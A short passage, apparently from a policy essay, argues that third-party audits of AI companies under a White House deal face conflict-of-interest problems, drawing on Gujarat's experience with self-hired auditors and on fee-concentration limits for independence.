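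In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complained of a giant loophole in the White House deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and might well gain from stricter rules, but Gujarat's experience supports her concern. Plants there also hired their own auditors, and the threat of losing a certificate had little effect until someone started checking the readings.

Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client will be hard to meet in such a small market. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the agreement, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its income from each client.
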